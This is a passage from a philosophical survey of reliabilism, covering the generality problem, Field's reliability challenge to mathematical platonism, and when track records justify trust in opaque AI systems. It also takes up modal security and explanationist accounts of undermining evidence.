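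It is also unclear how strongly the examples count against reliabilism. Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008), in *The instability of philosophical intuitions*, found that people were less willing to say that Truetemp knows the temperature after reading about a clear case of knowledge. James Beebe argues in *Reliabilism, Truetemp and New Perceptual Faculties* that the story leaves out too much. Real people who acquire a new sense adapt slowly and with difficulty, so the surgeon must also have given Truetemp the reorganised brain circuits and skills that others develop over time. Beebe finds that readers who realise this no longer think Truetemp's beliefs are unjustified.

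The two sides may partly mean different things by "justified". Mattey (2002), in *Lecture Notes, Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, Chapter 7*, quotes a later article in which Goldman distinguishes a belief formed by a proper method from one the believer can't be blamed for. Norman's belief could be justified in the first sense even if BonJour is right that he was irresponsible to hold it. *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* complicates the question of blame. Truetemp shows little curiosity about where his thoughts come from and takes no care to check them, but this is not his fault because the surgery caused it.

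### The generality problem

Whether Nagel's reply works depends on how one describes what Truetemp does. One can correctly say that he accepts strange thoughts without checking them, which is an unreliable process, or that he accepts the readings of an accurate thermometer, which is a reliable one. Every belief comes from a process that belongs to many types, and these can differ in reliability. Reliabilists therefore have to say which type determines whether the belief is justified, a difficulty known as the generality problem.

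Whether a belief is justified can depend on which record of accuracy is used. Suppose a doctor accepts the prediction of the AI model that identifies sex from retinal photographs, and the patient is a hospital patient with disease of the fovea. If justification required 75 percent accuracy, the doctor's belief would be justified by the model's record on all the hospital's photographs (78.6 percent) but not by its record on those showing this disease (69.4 percent).

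Goldman saw the difficulty in 1979. If a process type is so narrow that it has only one instance, it is perfectly reliable when that one belief is true and completely unreliable when it is false. He thought people ordinarily classify processes broadly, but he could not give an exact rule. Conee and Feldman insist that a solution must be principled. Picking a type in each case to give the verdict one already favours is easy, but it does not amount to a theory.

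Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, uses AI systems to work through the problem. An AI system labels a picture as containing a dog, and a user who cannot see the picture believes it. A good system is right more than 90 percent of the time in tests on pictures its developers set aside. But it would be wrong about most of the inputs it could receive, because many possible images are meaningless static and such systems usually have no "I don't know" output. They also make mistakes with realistic pictures. Researchers who tested one system on vehicles in unusual positions found that it misclassified 97 percent of the possible poses, for example labelling an overturned school bus a snowplough. Systems can also become unreliable when the world changes, as programs for predicting demand did when the pandemic changed what people bought.

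If the user's belief can be justified, as Buijsman thinks it can, then her process need not be reliable over every possible input. One option is to define the process more narrowly, perhaps as believing this system about clear photographs of upright objects. But most proposed rules classify processes by what happens in the believer's mind, and the user does the same thing every time, believing whatever the system tells her.

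Beebe proposed a different rule: keep dividing a type of process as long as the divisions affect how often it produces true beliefs. Critics showed that this ends in types that produce only true beliefs or only false ones. Suppose someone multiplies positive whole numbers by adding them, which gives the right answer only for 2 × 2. If "using addition to work out 2 × 2" counts as a process in its own right, it is perfectly reliable, and the belief that 2 × 2 = 4 is justified merely because it is true.

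Buijsman therefore keeps the process broad and restricts the range over which to measure its reliability. There are two restrictions:

- The inputs must be similar to the actual one. With numerical data, one could measure similarity by adding up the differences between two inputs, after scaling each difference by how much that feature normally varies.
- The contents must be similar too. If the system reports a hammer, the relevant cases are those in which it reports a hammer and those in which it ought to.

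For example, one program that classified faces by gender was right about 99 percent of the time for white men but only 65.3 percent of the time for the group it classified least accurately. On Buijsman's proposal, a user can be justified in believing its answer about a white man's face and unjustified in believing its answer about someone else's, even if she does the same thing both times and doesn't know that the program's accuracy varies. Buijsman accepts this sort of result. In the second case, believing the program may be the only rational thing for her to do, but she still lacks the kind of justification that reliabilists care about.

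Buijsman also requires that the reliability not be accidental. In an example from the philosophers David Henderson and Terence Horgan, a woman called Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday. It was yellow, and she now takes every yellow building for a barn. She happens to be in an area where all the yellow buildings are barns and many buildings of other colours are fake barns, so she is reliable there, but only by luck. The face program's accuracy with white men is not luck, because its developers trained it mainly on white men's faces.

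This answer is more principled than choosing types case by case, because nobody has to know where a system is reliable before deciding which cases are similar. But it only partly solves the generality problem. Buijsman does not say how large the range should be, only that it should not be so small that adding counts as a way to multiply or so large that static counts against the system. He also leaves a full account of accidental reliability to later work.

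### What reliabilists can say to Field

Goldman's theory, published ten years before Field's book, suggests a reply to Field. If mathematicians form their beliefs by a reliable process, those beliefs are justified whether or not anyone can explain the reliability. Goldman also applies the theory to simple truths of logic. A person who just "sees" that one is true has gone through a very fast mental process whose steps she cannot identify, much as some people who are gifted at calculation cannot say how they do it. On this view, a missing explanation matters only if it is evidence that the process is unreliable. In that case, the availability condition applies, and someone who ignores the evidence is in the same position as Jones.

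Reliabilists can agree with Field that we should doubt someone who claims to know the daily news from a remote village in Nepal. Experience shows that people with no source of information about a place are usually wrong about it, so the lack of any connection is good evidence of unreliability. We have no similar experience with numbers, because nobody has found a set of mathematical beliefs that arose without contact with numbers and then failed an independent check. Field could answer that a striking match between beliefs and facts is suspicious if nothing could explain it, even without such experience. The dispute would then be about what counts as evidence of unreliability, since both sides accept that such evidence undermines a belief.

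Anyone who adopts Buijsman's requirement that reliability not be an accident moves closer to Field's position, because something must then account for the reliability, even if the believer has no idea what. Training accounts for the face program's reliability. If Field is right that nothing could account for mathematicians' reliability under platonism, then that reliability would be accidental, and their beliefs would be unjustified by this reliabilist standard too.

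### Choosing a source

Suppose a clinic manager has to choose between two diagnostic programs that look alike, only one of which is reliable. Reliabilism implies that doctors who simply believe the program will have justified beliefs only if she buys the reliable one, but that doesn't help her choose.

Goldman does explain when a person is justified in believing something they do not yet believe. Roughly, they must have a reliable process available that would lead from their present state of mind to a justified belief. But the manager could not apply this test without knowing which of her available processes are reliable. She cannot find that out by assuming that a program's answers are correct and counting each one as a success, which philosophers call bootstrapping. She needs independent evidence, and computational reliabilism, a version of the theory for computer programs, tries to specify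 what kind. She is in the same position as BonJour's outside observer, who could not use Norman as a thermometer until he had found out that Norman was reliable.

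## The view that a good record is enough, even for an opaque AI system

A clinic manager choosing between two diagnostic programs can look at how each has done in trials. According to the record view, good results can justify her trust in a program even if nobody can explain them. Doctors have long reasoned this way, because many treatments worked before anyone knew why.

### The argument from medicine

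In October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient during an operation in Boston, and surgeons in other countries began using it within months. They could see that patients lay still and afterwards reported little or no pain. They had no good explanation of how ether worked, and scientists still only partly understand how general anaesthetics cause unconsciousness.

The philosopher Alex London argues from such cases in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Critics of medical AI say that doctors fail in a duty to the patient when they follow a program's advice that they cannot explain. London replies that doctors make opaque decisions more often than these critics realise. He thinks that where knowledge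 of causes is patchy, as it often is in medicine, explaining a result can matter less than producing it and verifying its accuracy.

Lithium is the same substance every year, whereas developers keep changing their programs and hospitals keep changing their scanners. A trial of one version may therefore provide little evidence about the next. This is a reason to test the new version, not to wait for an explanation of the old one.

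Doctors have also harmed patients by relying on a plausible explanation. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, patients given either of two such drugs died more than twice as often as patients given a placebo. When a good trial and a good explanation conflict, doctors have reason to go with the trial.

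### Two records of AI systems

Some AI systems now have records of this quality. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. In one group, two radiologists read each woman's breast X-rays without AI. In the other, an AI program scored the X-rays for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the lower-risk X-rays, and two read those with the highest risk.

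The radiologists who used AI found 80.5 percent of the cancers at screening, against 73.8 percent in the other group, and raised no more false alarms. The researchers counted a cancer as missed if doctors diagnosed it before the next screening was due. Missed cancers were 12 percent less common in the AI group, although a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Interim results had also shown a 44 percent cut in the radiologists' reading workload, according to a report on the trial by ecancer (January 2026).

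Randomly assigning the women probably made the two groups very similar, so the higher detection rate is good evidence that the new way of reading X-rays was better. We can draw this conclusion without knowing how the program recognised tumours. However, the record is of radiologists working with the program, so it does not show how well the program would do alone. The result also does not conflict with Field's view, because tumours leave traces on X-rays, and it is not hard to see how a program could have learned to detect them.

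Forecasting provides a different kind of record, because nobody knows the right answers when the AI systems give theirs. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (December 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but it was 20 points a year before that.

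A common worry about AI tests is that the answers may have been in the system's training data. That can't happen when the answer depends on an event that hasn't happened yet. Someone who uses a forecast still has to act before the event, so they have to rely on how earlier forecasts turned out. That record usually supports a degree of confidence. If a forecaster gives many events a 70 percent chance and about 70 percent of them happen, it is reasonable to be 70 percent confident that the next event given that chance will happen.

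### Computational reliabilism

Computational reliabilism is the most developed account of what a program's good record should include. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, first set it out in full for computer simulations, such as those that predict the course of an epidemic. They were responding to the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who had pointed out that a simulation involves far too many steps for any person to follow. If believing a simulation's results required checking every step, as a mathematician can with a proof, nobody would be justified in believing them.

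Durán and Formanek adapt Goldman's theory, arguing that a person's belief in a result is justified if it comes from a reliable simulation. But they also require researchers to have reasons to think that their methods for establishing reliability are themselves reliable, a requirement Goldman rejected. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may begin by placing households at random. Nobody should trust its results if the random number generator is faulty. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

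They list four sources of a simulation's reliability:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program solves the intended mathematical model correctly, and validation compares its results with observations of the world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several different models and see whether they agree. Two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy, one of which represented individual people while the other treated local populations as uniform, agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. The second put the share of people affected 5 to 10 percent higher.
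- **A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.** Programmers learn which techniques have worked before and which have failed.
- **Expert knowledge.** Experts choose the assumptions and judge whether the results fall within a plausible range.

Only some of this evidence is a record of success in the ordinary sense, because verification compares a program with mathematics and robustness analysis compares models with one another.

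In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán extends the theory to machine learning. On his account, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm gives true outputs most of the time, and people must have designed, coded and maintained it using what he calls reliability indicators, of which there are three kinds.

| Kind of indicator | What it covers | Example |
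|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Accuracy, error rates and the handling of data | Comparing a predicted course of disease with the records of earlier patients |
| Scientific practice | Building established concepts and theories into the program | A drug-search program that uses known links between genes, diseases and drugs |
| Social assessment | Debate, replication and further testing by other people | Doctors debating whether a drug that the program suggested is safe for every patient |

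Durán thinks good technical performance is necessary but not sufficient, and the second kind of indicator plainly includes theory. He draws a comparison with a microscope, which people trust partly because its makers used the laws of optics to build and calibrate it. The drug-search program in the table is BenevolentAI, which identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Durán imagines a second program that suggests a drug from patterns in data alone, with no medical knowledge built in. He thinks researchers should not take its suggestion at face value, but could believe it once clinical trials had supported it and they had related it to what they knew about the disease.

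The network that sorted faces into criminals and non-criminals shows why Durán asks for more than accuracy. When its builders retrained it on randomly labeled photographs, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, about chance. This suggests that the original network had found a real pattern in the photographs. But the photographs of criminals and non-criminals may have differed in ways unrelated to crime, and Durán objects that no theory of crime connects the pattern with being a criminal.

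A more troubling example is a program that predicted the risks of patients with pneumonia and rated those with asthma as low-risk. This was statistically accurate, but the ratings reflected differences in the care patients received, while doctors expected them to show each patient's risk under the same care. A hospital that sent asthma patients home because of their low scores might have taken away the care that kept those scores low. More tests of the same kind would not have revealed this problem, because finding it required knowing how hospitals treat asthma.

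Computational reliabilism therefore relies on more than past success. A supporter of the record view could still accept most of it, because using theory to interpret a record is different from explaining why the program succeeds. In principle, a hospital could have discovered the problem with the pneumonia program by sending some asthma patients home at random. Medical knowledge made this dangerous experiment unnecessary, but it did not explain how the program worked.

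Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that using heat maps and similar aids to see what a program is doing only moves the problem. These aids come from a second program, which may be as opaque as the first, and the user then needs a reason to trust it. This argument is weaker against programs simple enough for a person to read directly. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that medicine and other sensitive fields should avoid opaque programs altogether.

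### Baron, Fan and Robertson on reliance and trust

Suppose someone finds an alien device that recommends recipes, and over months of use she likes nearly all of them. The philosopher Sam Baron describes a case like this in a radio interview, Philosopher's Zone's *AI, reliability and trust* (2025). He thinks she can rely on the device even if nobody could, in principle, explain how it works. Durán's definition seems to make her justification depend on how the aliens built it, which she can't find out. Baron's verdict is more plausible, at least for recipes.

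The example is less of a problem for Field than it may appear, because the owner's view of the device does not rule out an explanation of its success. The device is a physical object that somebody made, and she can assume that something about it accounts for its success, even if no human could ever understand what.

Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, responds to the common claim that AI must be explainable because people cannot trust it otherwise. He argues that some kinds of trust do require an explanation, but that those kinds of trust are not appropriate for AI. In an interview, he describes reliance as little more than being willing to use something, such as a ladder. With moderate trust, a person might also stop questioning whether to use a system, or give it the authority to make certain decisions, much as one gives a lawyer power of attorney. A good record can be enough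 for reliance and for no longer questioning whether to use a system.

Strong trust involves expecting goodwill or moral commitment. Someone who trusts a friend to look after her cat may expect him to care about not letting her down, which is reasonable only if she understands why he acts as he does. Baron finds it implausible that present AI systems have anything like goodwill, so he thinks trusting them in this way is a mistake. People can still strongly trust those who design and deploy the systems.

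Ning Fan replied in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025). According to Robertson's *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), Baron holds that people with good evidence from past cases can appropriately trust AI systems that nobody can explain, while Fan holds that the opacity of these systems disqualifies them. Robertson argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan thinks.

Some of the disagreement may be about words. Trust is a user's attitude, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the system, and people often trust things that do not deserve it. Even if it is reasonable to stop asking questions about a system, the system may still not be trustworthy. But someone who sides with Fan should say what an explanation would add beyond further evidence that the system will keep working. The best candidate is probably knowledge of when the system will fail. Baron accepts that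 explanations make it easier to rely on a system. He also suggests that society might be morally better off if people were slower to rely on things they do not understand, even if this made them less efficient.

Other philosophers are less favourable to the record view. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, opposes trusting AI that produces text and images. Duede argues that believing deep learning is reliable needs a different justification from believing that instruments or experts are.

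### Rare but grave errors

Suppose a face-recognition program has correctly identified thousands of suspects and then places an innocent person at the scene of a murder. The mistake hardly changes the program's success rate, but Humphreys thinks it can be a reason to stop regarding the program as reliable, because the severity of a source's errors matters as well as their number.

The Ariane 5 rocket, for example, destroyed itself about 37 seconds into a flight in 1996. Its guidance software included parts from the Ariane 4, where they had worked properly. The Ariane 5 flew differently, and its horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the space the software set aside for it.

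Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, accepts that such errors are a serious challenge, and argues that the right response depends on their cause. If the error was a random fault, the user has had bad luck and can go on regarding the program as reliable. To find out, she can run the program again under similar conditions, since a random fault is very unlikely to produce the same grave error twice. If the error does recur, there is probably something wrong with the evidence that the program was reliable. Durán distinguishes three possibilities:

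- The evidence may not apply to new conditions. If developers tested a program on uncovered faces and people start wearing surgical masks, users should suspend their trust until the masks come off or the developers adapt the program.
- The evidence may have been the wrong kind from the start, like the accuracy score of the criminal-face network. Users should replace it with something better.
- A necessary check may be missing. NarxCare, a program that assesses patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. Durán thinks that doctors and others should scrutinise critical results like this one and overrule the program if necessary.

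The rerun test is the weakest part of this reply. Some AI systems choose their outputs partly at random, so a flawed system might make a particular dangerous mistake only once in fifty runs. A single clean rerun would then be little evidence that the system is reliable. Durán also treats the Ariane 5 failure as a case of relying on the wrong indicator, but that launch could not be repeated.

A supporter of the record view could instead keep a separate record of grave errors, but this takes a lot of testing. If a program makes no grave errors in 1,000 independent tests, its true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. A program with that rate would have about a 5 percent chance of making no grave errors in 1,000 tests.

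Durán also replies that Humphreys seems to expect more than any theory of justification can provide. Explanations don't rule out grave errors either, since the Ariane engineers were using software that people had written and could read. But Durán says that formal verification, a mathematical check of the code itself, would have detected the fault, which the program's good record had not revealed.

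### Believing a result and acting on it

A judge deciding whether to release a prisoner may see a score from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether people will reoffend. Smart, James and colleagues (2020) accept in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* that a reliable program can justify beliefs without an explanation, but they argue that reliability cannot morally justify keeping someone in prison. They say the prisoner must be able to contest the decision, and someone must be accountable for it. The prisoner cannot tell the program about extenuating circumstances, and its score is based on what happened in a large group of people, not on what caused his own behaviour.

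Their remedy is for institutions to adopt human procedures that let people challenge the program's predictions and hold its designers and users responsible, rather than to explain why the program is reliable. Durán and Jongsma similarly argue that in medicine, a reliable program can justify a doctor's belief about what is wrong with a patient, but people still have to deliberate about what to do.

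A supporter of the record view can accept all this, because the view is about when to believe an output. But in practice the two questions overlap. A prisoner who wants to show that his score is wrong may need to know which facts about him went into it, and whether the people in the program's tests were like him. He cannot learn either from the overall success rate.

### Users and stakes

A police officer sends a robot into a suspected bomb laboratory, and her screen shows the label "door, 100%". *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) discusses this kind of case, using a rescue robot from the KIARA project. An inexperienced user might conclude that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the program's limits would be more cautious. Both users see the same output, but only one of them may have a reliable way of forming beliefs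 from it. Schmidt and Blatt therefore think one should assess the reliability of the person and the program together.

The robot also maps radiation. Its developers designed the map for radiation from solid objects, so it could mislead an officer in a contaminated laboratory, where the radiation may come from something else. She needs to know this to judge when to trust the map.

Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the success rate required for reliability depends on what is at stake. They use a well-known example in which someone remembers that the bank is open on Saturdays and decides to come back tomorrow instead of queuing. If little depends on it, most people might say he knows the bank will be open, but if a mistake would be disastrous, they might say he doesn't know until he has checked. Philosophers disagree about whether practical consequences can affect knowledge in this way, but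 even those who deny it could agree that a bomb disposal team should ask for better evidence before acting.

Defenders of the record view can accept both points as advice about what to test. The Swedish trial already measured how well radiologists did when they used the program. When the stakes are higher, tests should be larger and report false alarms and missed dangers separately, but these results are still evidence about past performance.

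Most users, however, cannot assess such evidence, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it for them. They say certifiers need test results and also a "construction model" from the developers, which describes the system's main parts, how they work together, the problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them. A construction model could help a certifier work out where the robot is likely to go wrong, though it would not explain why a neural network is so often right about doors.

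## Whether a missing explanation undermines a belief

A hospital that buys a diagnostic program because of its track record may not know why the program works, but it has no reason to think an explanation is impossible. Field's objection to mathematical platonism concerned beliefs whose reliability does appear impossible to explain, and he held that this appearance undermines them. Clarke-Doane disagrees. For the objection to work, "explain the reliability" must mean something that mathematical realists, who think mathematical truths do not depend on what anyone thinks, appear unable to do. Their inability must also be a reason for them to give up their beliefs. Clarke-Doane considers several meanings and argues that none meets both conditions.

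### Safety and sensitivity

Two of these meanings come from theories of knowledge. Philosophers state them in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been, and call a world near if it is much like the actual one. Suppose a person uses a method M to form the belief that p, and let B(p) mean that she believes p by that method. Clarke-Doane and Baras (2019), in *Modal Security*, define the two properties roughly as follows:

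- **Safety.** She could not easily have gone wrong about p, or about anything similar enough to p, by using M. In symbols, if B(q) then q, in every nearby world and for every q similar enough to p.
- **Sensitivity.** If p had been false and she had used M, she would not have believed p. In symbols, ¬p □→ ¬B(p), where ¬ means "not" and □→ means "if the first were so, the second would be so".

Suppose an archive's climate system keeps a room at 20 degrees, and the thermometer on the wall is stuck at 20. As long as nobody would use the thermometer anywhere else, an archivist who reads it could not easily be wrong, so her belief about the temperature is safe. But her belief is not sensitive, because the thermometer would have shown 20 even if the room had been at 15.

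Safety has to cover similar questions because a bad method can answer one question correctly every time. Someone with faulty rules for calculating tips might always get $2.00 for 20 percent of $9.98, which is correct to the nearest cent, but get the tip wrong on other bills.

A true belief is unsafe if either the belief or the truth could easily have been different while the other stayed the same. Most philosophers think that mathematical truths are necessary, meaning true in every possible world, so these truths could not have been different. To show that mathematical beliefs are safe, a realist then has to argue that people could not easily have had different ones. Clarke-Doane suggests that evolution may have made elementary mathematical beliefs almost inevitable, and that mathematicians accept the theories that best organise them. If that way of choosing theories is also safe, then beliefs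 in the theories are safe too.

He admits that this is speculative. An ancestor who saw three wolves go behind a rock and two come out needed to believe that one was still there, but needed no belief about the number one. Evolution therefore explains beliefs about people's surroundings more clearly than beliefs about numbers themselves. But Field claimed that an explanation appears impossible in principle, and even a promising argument with gaps casts doubt on that claim.

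Sensitivity looks even easier to show. A belief is insensitive only if the person would still have held it if it were false, and there are no possible worlds where a necessary truth is false. On the standard theory of such conditionals, any belief in a necessary truth is therefore sensitive. The philosopher David Lewis wrote that believing a necessary truth is "an infallible method of being right", no matter how one came to believe it.

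This defence may seem too easy. If someone decides whether 1,009 is prime by tossing a coin and gets the answer yes, her belief is necessarily true, but she isn't justified in holding it. Lewis's point applies to her as much as to a mathematician. Safety distinguishes them, because she could easily have got the answer no, or tossed the coin for 1,011 and wrongly concluded that it was prime. The realist's defence therefore depends mainly on safety.

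Field thinks we can sensibly ask what would follow if a mathematical truth were false. For example, if the axiom of choice were false, some theorems that depend on it would fail. We can then ask whether people would still have believed the axiom, and perhaps they would. Clarke-Doane replies that ordinary beliefs would fail this test too. Some philosophers deny that atoms arranged in the shape of a car make up a further object, a car. If they were right, people would still believe in cars. Anyone who gives up mathematics because it fails this version of the test should therefore stop believing in cars too.

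A different proposal is that mathematical facts must help explain why people believe them. Clarke-Doane thinks they might, since science uses mathematics almost everywhere, including in its explanations of how people think. He also doubts that the lack of such an explanation would matter if people's mathematical beliefs are safe and sensitive.

### Probability and coincidence

A critic could answer that it would be a massive coincidence if mathematicians' beliefs matched the facts and nothing explained the match. Clarke-Doane asks in what sense the match would be improbable. If the critic means that the evidence does not support it, she is assuming what she needs to prove. If she means that its objective chance is low, he has the following reply:

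1. A mathematical truth p is necessary, so Pr(p) = 1.
2. If people were almost bound to believe p, then the probability that they believe it is close to 1, say 0.99.
3. Since p cannot be false, the only way for "p is true and people believe p" to fail is for people not to believe p. Its probability is therefore also 0.99.
4. Whenever p is true and people believe p, their belief is true. So it was almost certain that they would have a true belief.

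The second step repeats the speculative claim about evolution, but the rest is sound. Explanationists, who think that justified belief or knowledge needs an explanatory link with the facts, can accept the calculation. They object that it derives the match from two separate facts without explaining why those facts agree.

Bhogal, in *Explanationism vs Modalism in Debunking (and Theory Choice)*, supports this complaint with an example from physics. Protons and electrons have opposite charges of exactly the same size. Imagine a theory that treats each charge as a separate basic law, with no connection between them. Given this theory, each charge is certain and so is the match. Physicists would still count the unexplained match against the theory and look for a better one. Explaining each side of a match separately does not explain the match, just as describing the physics of each of fifty coin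 tosses would not explain why they all came up heads.

The example shows that a high probability does not remove the need for an explanation. It gives weaker support to the claim that anyone should stop believing particular mathematical truths. Bhogal concludes only that there is some reason to reject either realism or the match between beliefs and facts, and leaves open whether particular beliefs remain justified. The argument is about morality, but Bhogal presents it as close in spirit to Field's. Applied to mathematics, it fits Liggins's reading of Field, according to which Field is arguing against platonism, not arithmetic.

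### Modal security and the stuck machine

Clarke-Doane and Baras defend a principle called modal security, on which evidence undermines a belief only if it gives a reason to doubt that the belief is safe or that it is sensitive. Such a reason need not be enough to undermine the belief. Suppose you learn that a mad scientist rolled a die and would have put your brain in a vat if the die had not landed on six. You could easily have been wrong about having hands, but since the die landed on six, you need not doubt that you have them.

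If modal security is true, and Field gives realists no reason to doubt that their beliefs are safe and sensitive, then the missing explanation does not undermine those beliefs. They could still be false, or unjustified for some other reason. Clarke-Doane notes that a believer in God could defend her beliefs the same way if she could argue that they are necessary if true and that she could not easily have believed otherwise.

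Modal security handles simple cases well. If someone learns that a pill has been giving her random beliefs about some subject, she should give them up, and modal security allows for this because she could easily have had the opposite beliefs. But the case doesn't favour modal security over explanationism, because the pill also removes any explanatory link between her beliefs and the facts. Korman and Locke (2023), in *Modal Security and Evolutionary Debunking*, think the lack of this link is what undermines her beliefs.

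A better test needs a belief that seems safe and sensitive but that the believer clearly should give up. Clarke-Doane discusses a machine that sorts logical formulas into valid and invalid. A valid formula, such as "if p, then p", is true whatever its letters stand for.

1. Independent checks have confirmed all the machine's outputs except the last five, which are all "valid".
2. A user believes the machine about those five formulas. She has no other beliefs about which formulas are valid.
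3. A source she trusts tells her that the machine was stuck on "valid" for the last five.
4. She ought to give up her five beliefs. Nothing suggests that the formulas are invalid, so the news is undermining evidence and not contradicting evidence.
5. The news gives her no reason to doubt that her beliefs are sensitive. A valid formula is necessarily valid, so there is no possible world where it is invalid and she still believes the machine.
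6. It also seems to give her no reason to doubt that they are safe. The formulas could not easily have been invalid, and a stuck machine could not easily have called them anything else.

If all six steps are right, modal security is false. Clarke-Doane rejects the last step. The machine could easily have received an invalid formula while it was stuck, and would have called that valid too. So the user could easily have had a false belief about validity, even though she could not easily have been wrong about these five formulas. He thinks that if she knew the machine could not easily have received an invalid formula, it would be hard to see why the news should bother her.

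His reply assumes that beliefs about validity form a kind, and that one should assess the safety of the whole kind. If her belief about the fifth formula were a kind by itself, the news would undermine every belief of that kind without showing that any of them could easily have been false. Clarke-Doane finds it intuitive that beliefs about validity are a kind and that "the last belief formed by the machine" is not. But he concedes that modal security may fail without a principled argument for this, and compares the difficulty to the generality problem for reliabilism. In their later paper, he and Baras refer to "similar enough" propositions instead of kinds, but they have no general account of similarity either.

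Suppose the machine's owner had fixed the list of five formulas in advance, so that the machine could not easily have received any others. If the user knew that he chose them because they were valid, she could keep her beliefs. But if he chose them because he liked how they looked, learning that the machine was stuck seems to undermine her beliefs as much as before. This second case is awkward for Clarke-Doane, although he could reply that the owner might easily have liked the look of an invalid formula.

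Other attempts to find a counterexample to modal security have been less successful. David Faraci imagines a random number generator that produces only prime numbers in every possible world. Clarke-Doane and Baras object that a generator that can only produce primes is not random. Bogardus and Perrin (2020) reject modal security in *Knowledge is Believing Something Because It's True*, but they agree with Clarke-Doane and Baras about this case.

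Even if some version of modal security is true, it may not protect the realist. Her argument that her belief in 2 + 3 = 5 is safe starts from the premise that 2 + 3 necessarily equals 5. If the missing explanation undermines her mathematical beliefs, it also undermines this premise, and so removes her reason for thinking that the belief is safe. Korman and Locke make this point about morality. A supporter of Field can therefore accept that evidence undermines a belief only if it leaves the person unable to justify the claim that the belief is safe and sensitive, and say that the missing explanation does this.

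On a stronger principle, only evidence that a belief is *not* safe or *not* sensitive could undermine it. This would protect the realist, but it fails in everyday cases. Suppose Wanda believes that worms are insects because Abe told her so, and she trusts Abe only because Ben vouched for him. If she learns that Ben is unreliable, she should stop relying on Abe, even though she has no evidence that Abe is unreliable. Clarke-Doane and Baras revised their principle to allow for such chains, but Korman and Locke argue that the revised principle no longer blocks the attack on realism. This shows only that modal security has not ruled out the possibility that a missing explanation undermines beliefs.

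### Korman and Locke's explanationist principle

In *An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat*, Korman and Locke (2021) start with an ordinary case. Nysha reads in a book that there are monarch butterflies in Namibia, then learns that the author knew nothing about the country and was making things up. She should give up her belief, and a natural explanation is that the facts about Namibia had nothing to do with what she read.

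Their mathematical example poses a harder problem for modal security. Fred believes Fermat's last theorem because he thinks a mathematician told him there was a proof. He then learns that his informant belonged to a society of Fermat's descendants, who know no mathematics and tell people there is a proof to profit from the theorem's fame. They had singled Fred out, and they always reach their targets. While Fred still believes the theorem, he will think that it could not have been false and that he could not easily have failed to believe it. His belief therefore looks safe to him, but he ought to give it up.

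Defenders of modal security can reply that Fred's method was to believe people with ulterior motives, which could easily have given him false beliefs about other theorems. Korman and Locke recognise that this reply may work if we describe his method that way. They present the case as a problem for simple versions of the safety view, not as a refutation of every version.

It is hard to say what sort of explanatory link a belief needs. Korman and Locke consider a series of principles, each of which says that a belief is undermined if the person is not entitled to think that a certain condition holds. They find a problem with all but the last.

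| Proposed condition | Case that causes trouble |
|---|---|
| The fact itself helps to explain the belief | Tomorrow's sunrise does not explain why anyone believes today that the sun will rise tomorrow, but the belief is reasonable |
| Some fact from the same subject area helps to explain the belief | Some fact about Namibia helps to explain why the book contains the name "Namibia", but Nysha's belief is still undermined |
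| The fact explains the belief, or something else explains both | A proton in a detector causes a streak, and also causes Jack to believe in the streak, but only because a scientist who knew no physics implanted this habit in him |
| The facts that explain the belief support it | Sonya thinks her lights are on because of a switch that turns out to control another room, but she could see the switch only because her lights were on |
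| The facts that the person treats as reasons support the belief, given everything else she ought to accept | None of the cases above |

The last condition gives the right result for Sonya because she treats the switch's position as her reason, and the position no longer supports her belief once she knows what the switch controls. Past sunrises, by contrast, do support the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow.

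This principle is more plausible than the earlier ones but further from Field's demand, because it requires good reasons and does not mention an explanation of reliability. Korman and Locke still call it explanationist because they think a person can treat a fact as a reason only if that fact helps to explain her belief. They also admit that the principle relies on an unexplained notion of support. For example, it does not settle whether an axiom's obviousness supports the axiom, as a mathematician might say. The principle does block one easy reply to Field, because mathematical facts could play a part in the science of how people form beliefs without being anyone's reasons.

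### Knowledge as believing something because it is true

Bogardus and Perrin argue that to know something is to believe it because it is true. The truth need not be the whole explanation for the belief, but the explanation must fail without it. To test this, one starts with a full explanation and removes details for as long as it still works. If someone believes there is a cup on the table because she sees it, one can leave out the colour of the walls but not the cup.

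Bogardus and Perrin's main argument against safety and sensitivity involves an atomic clock. At 8:22 Smith looks at the clock, which is working perfectly, and believes it is 8:22. Someone has left a radioactive substance nearby that could decay at any moment, and the decay would freeze the clock at "8:22". Smith could easily have looked a minute earlier or later and seen a frozen clock, so her belief is neither safe nor sensitive. But they think she obviously knows the time, because the danger never affected the clock.

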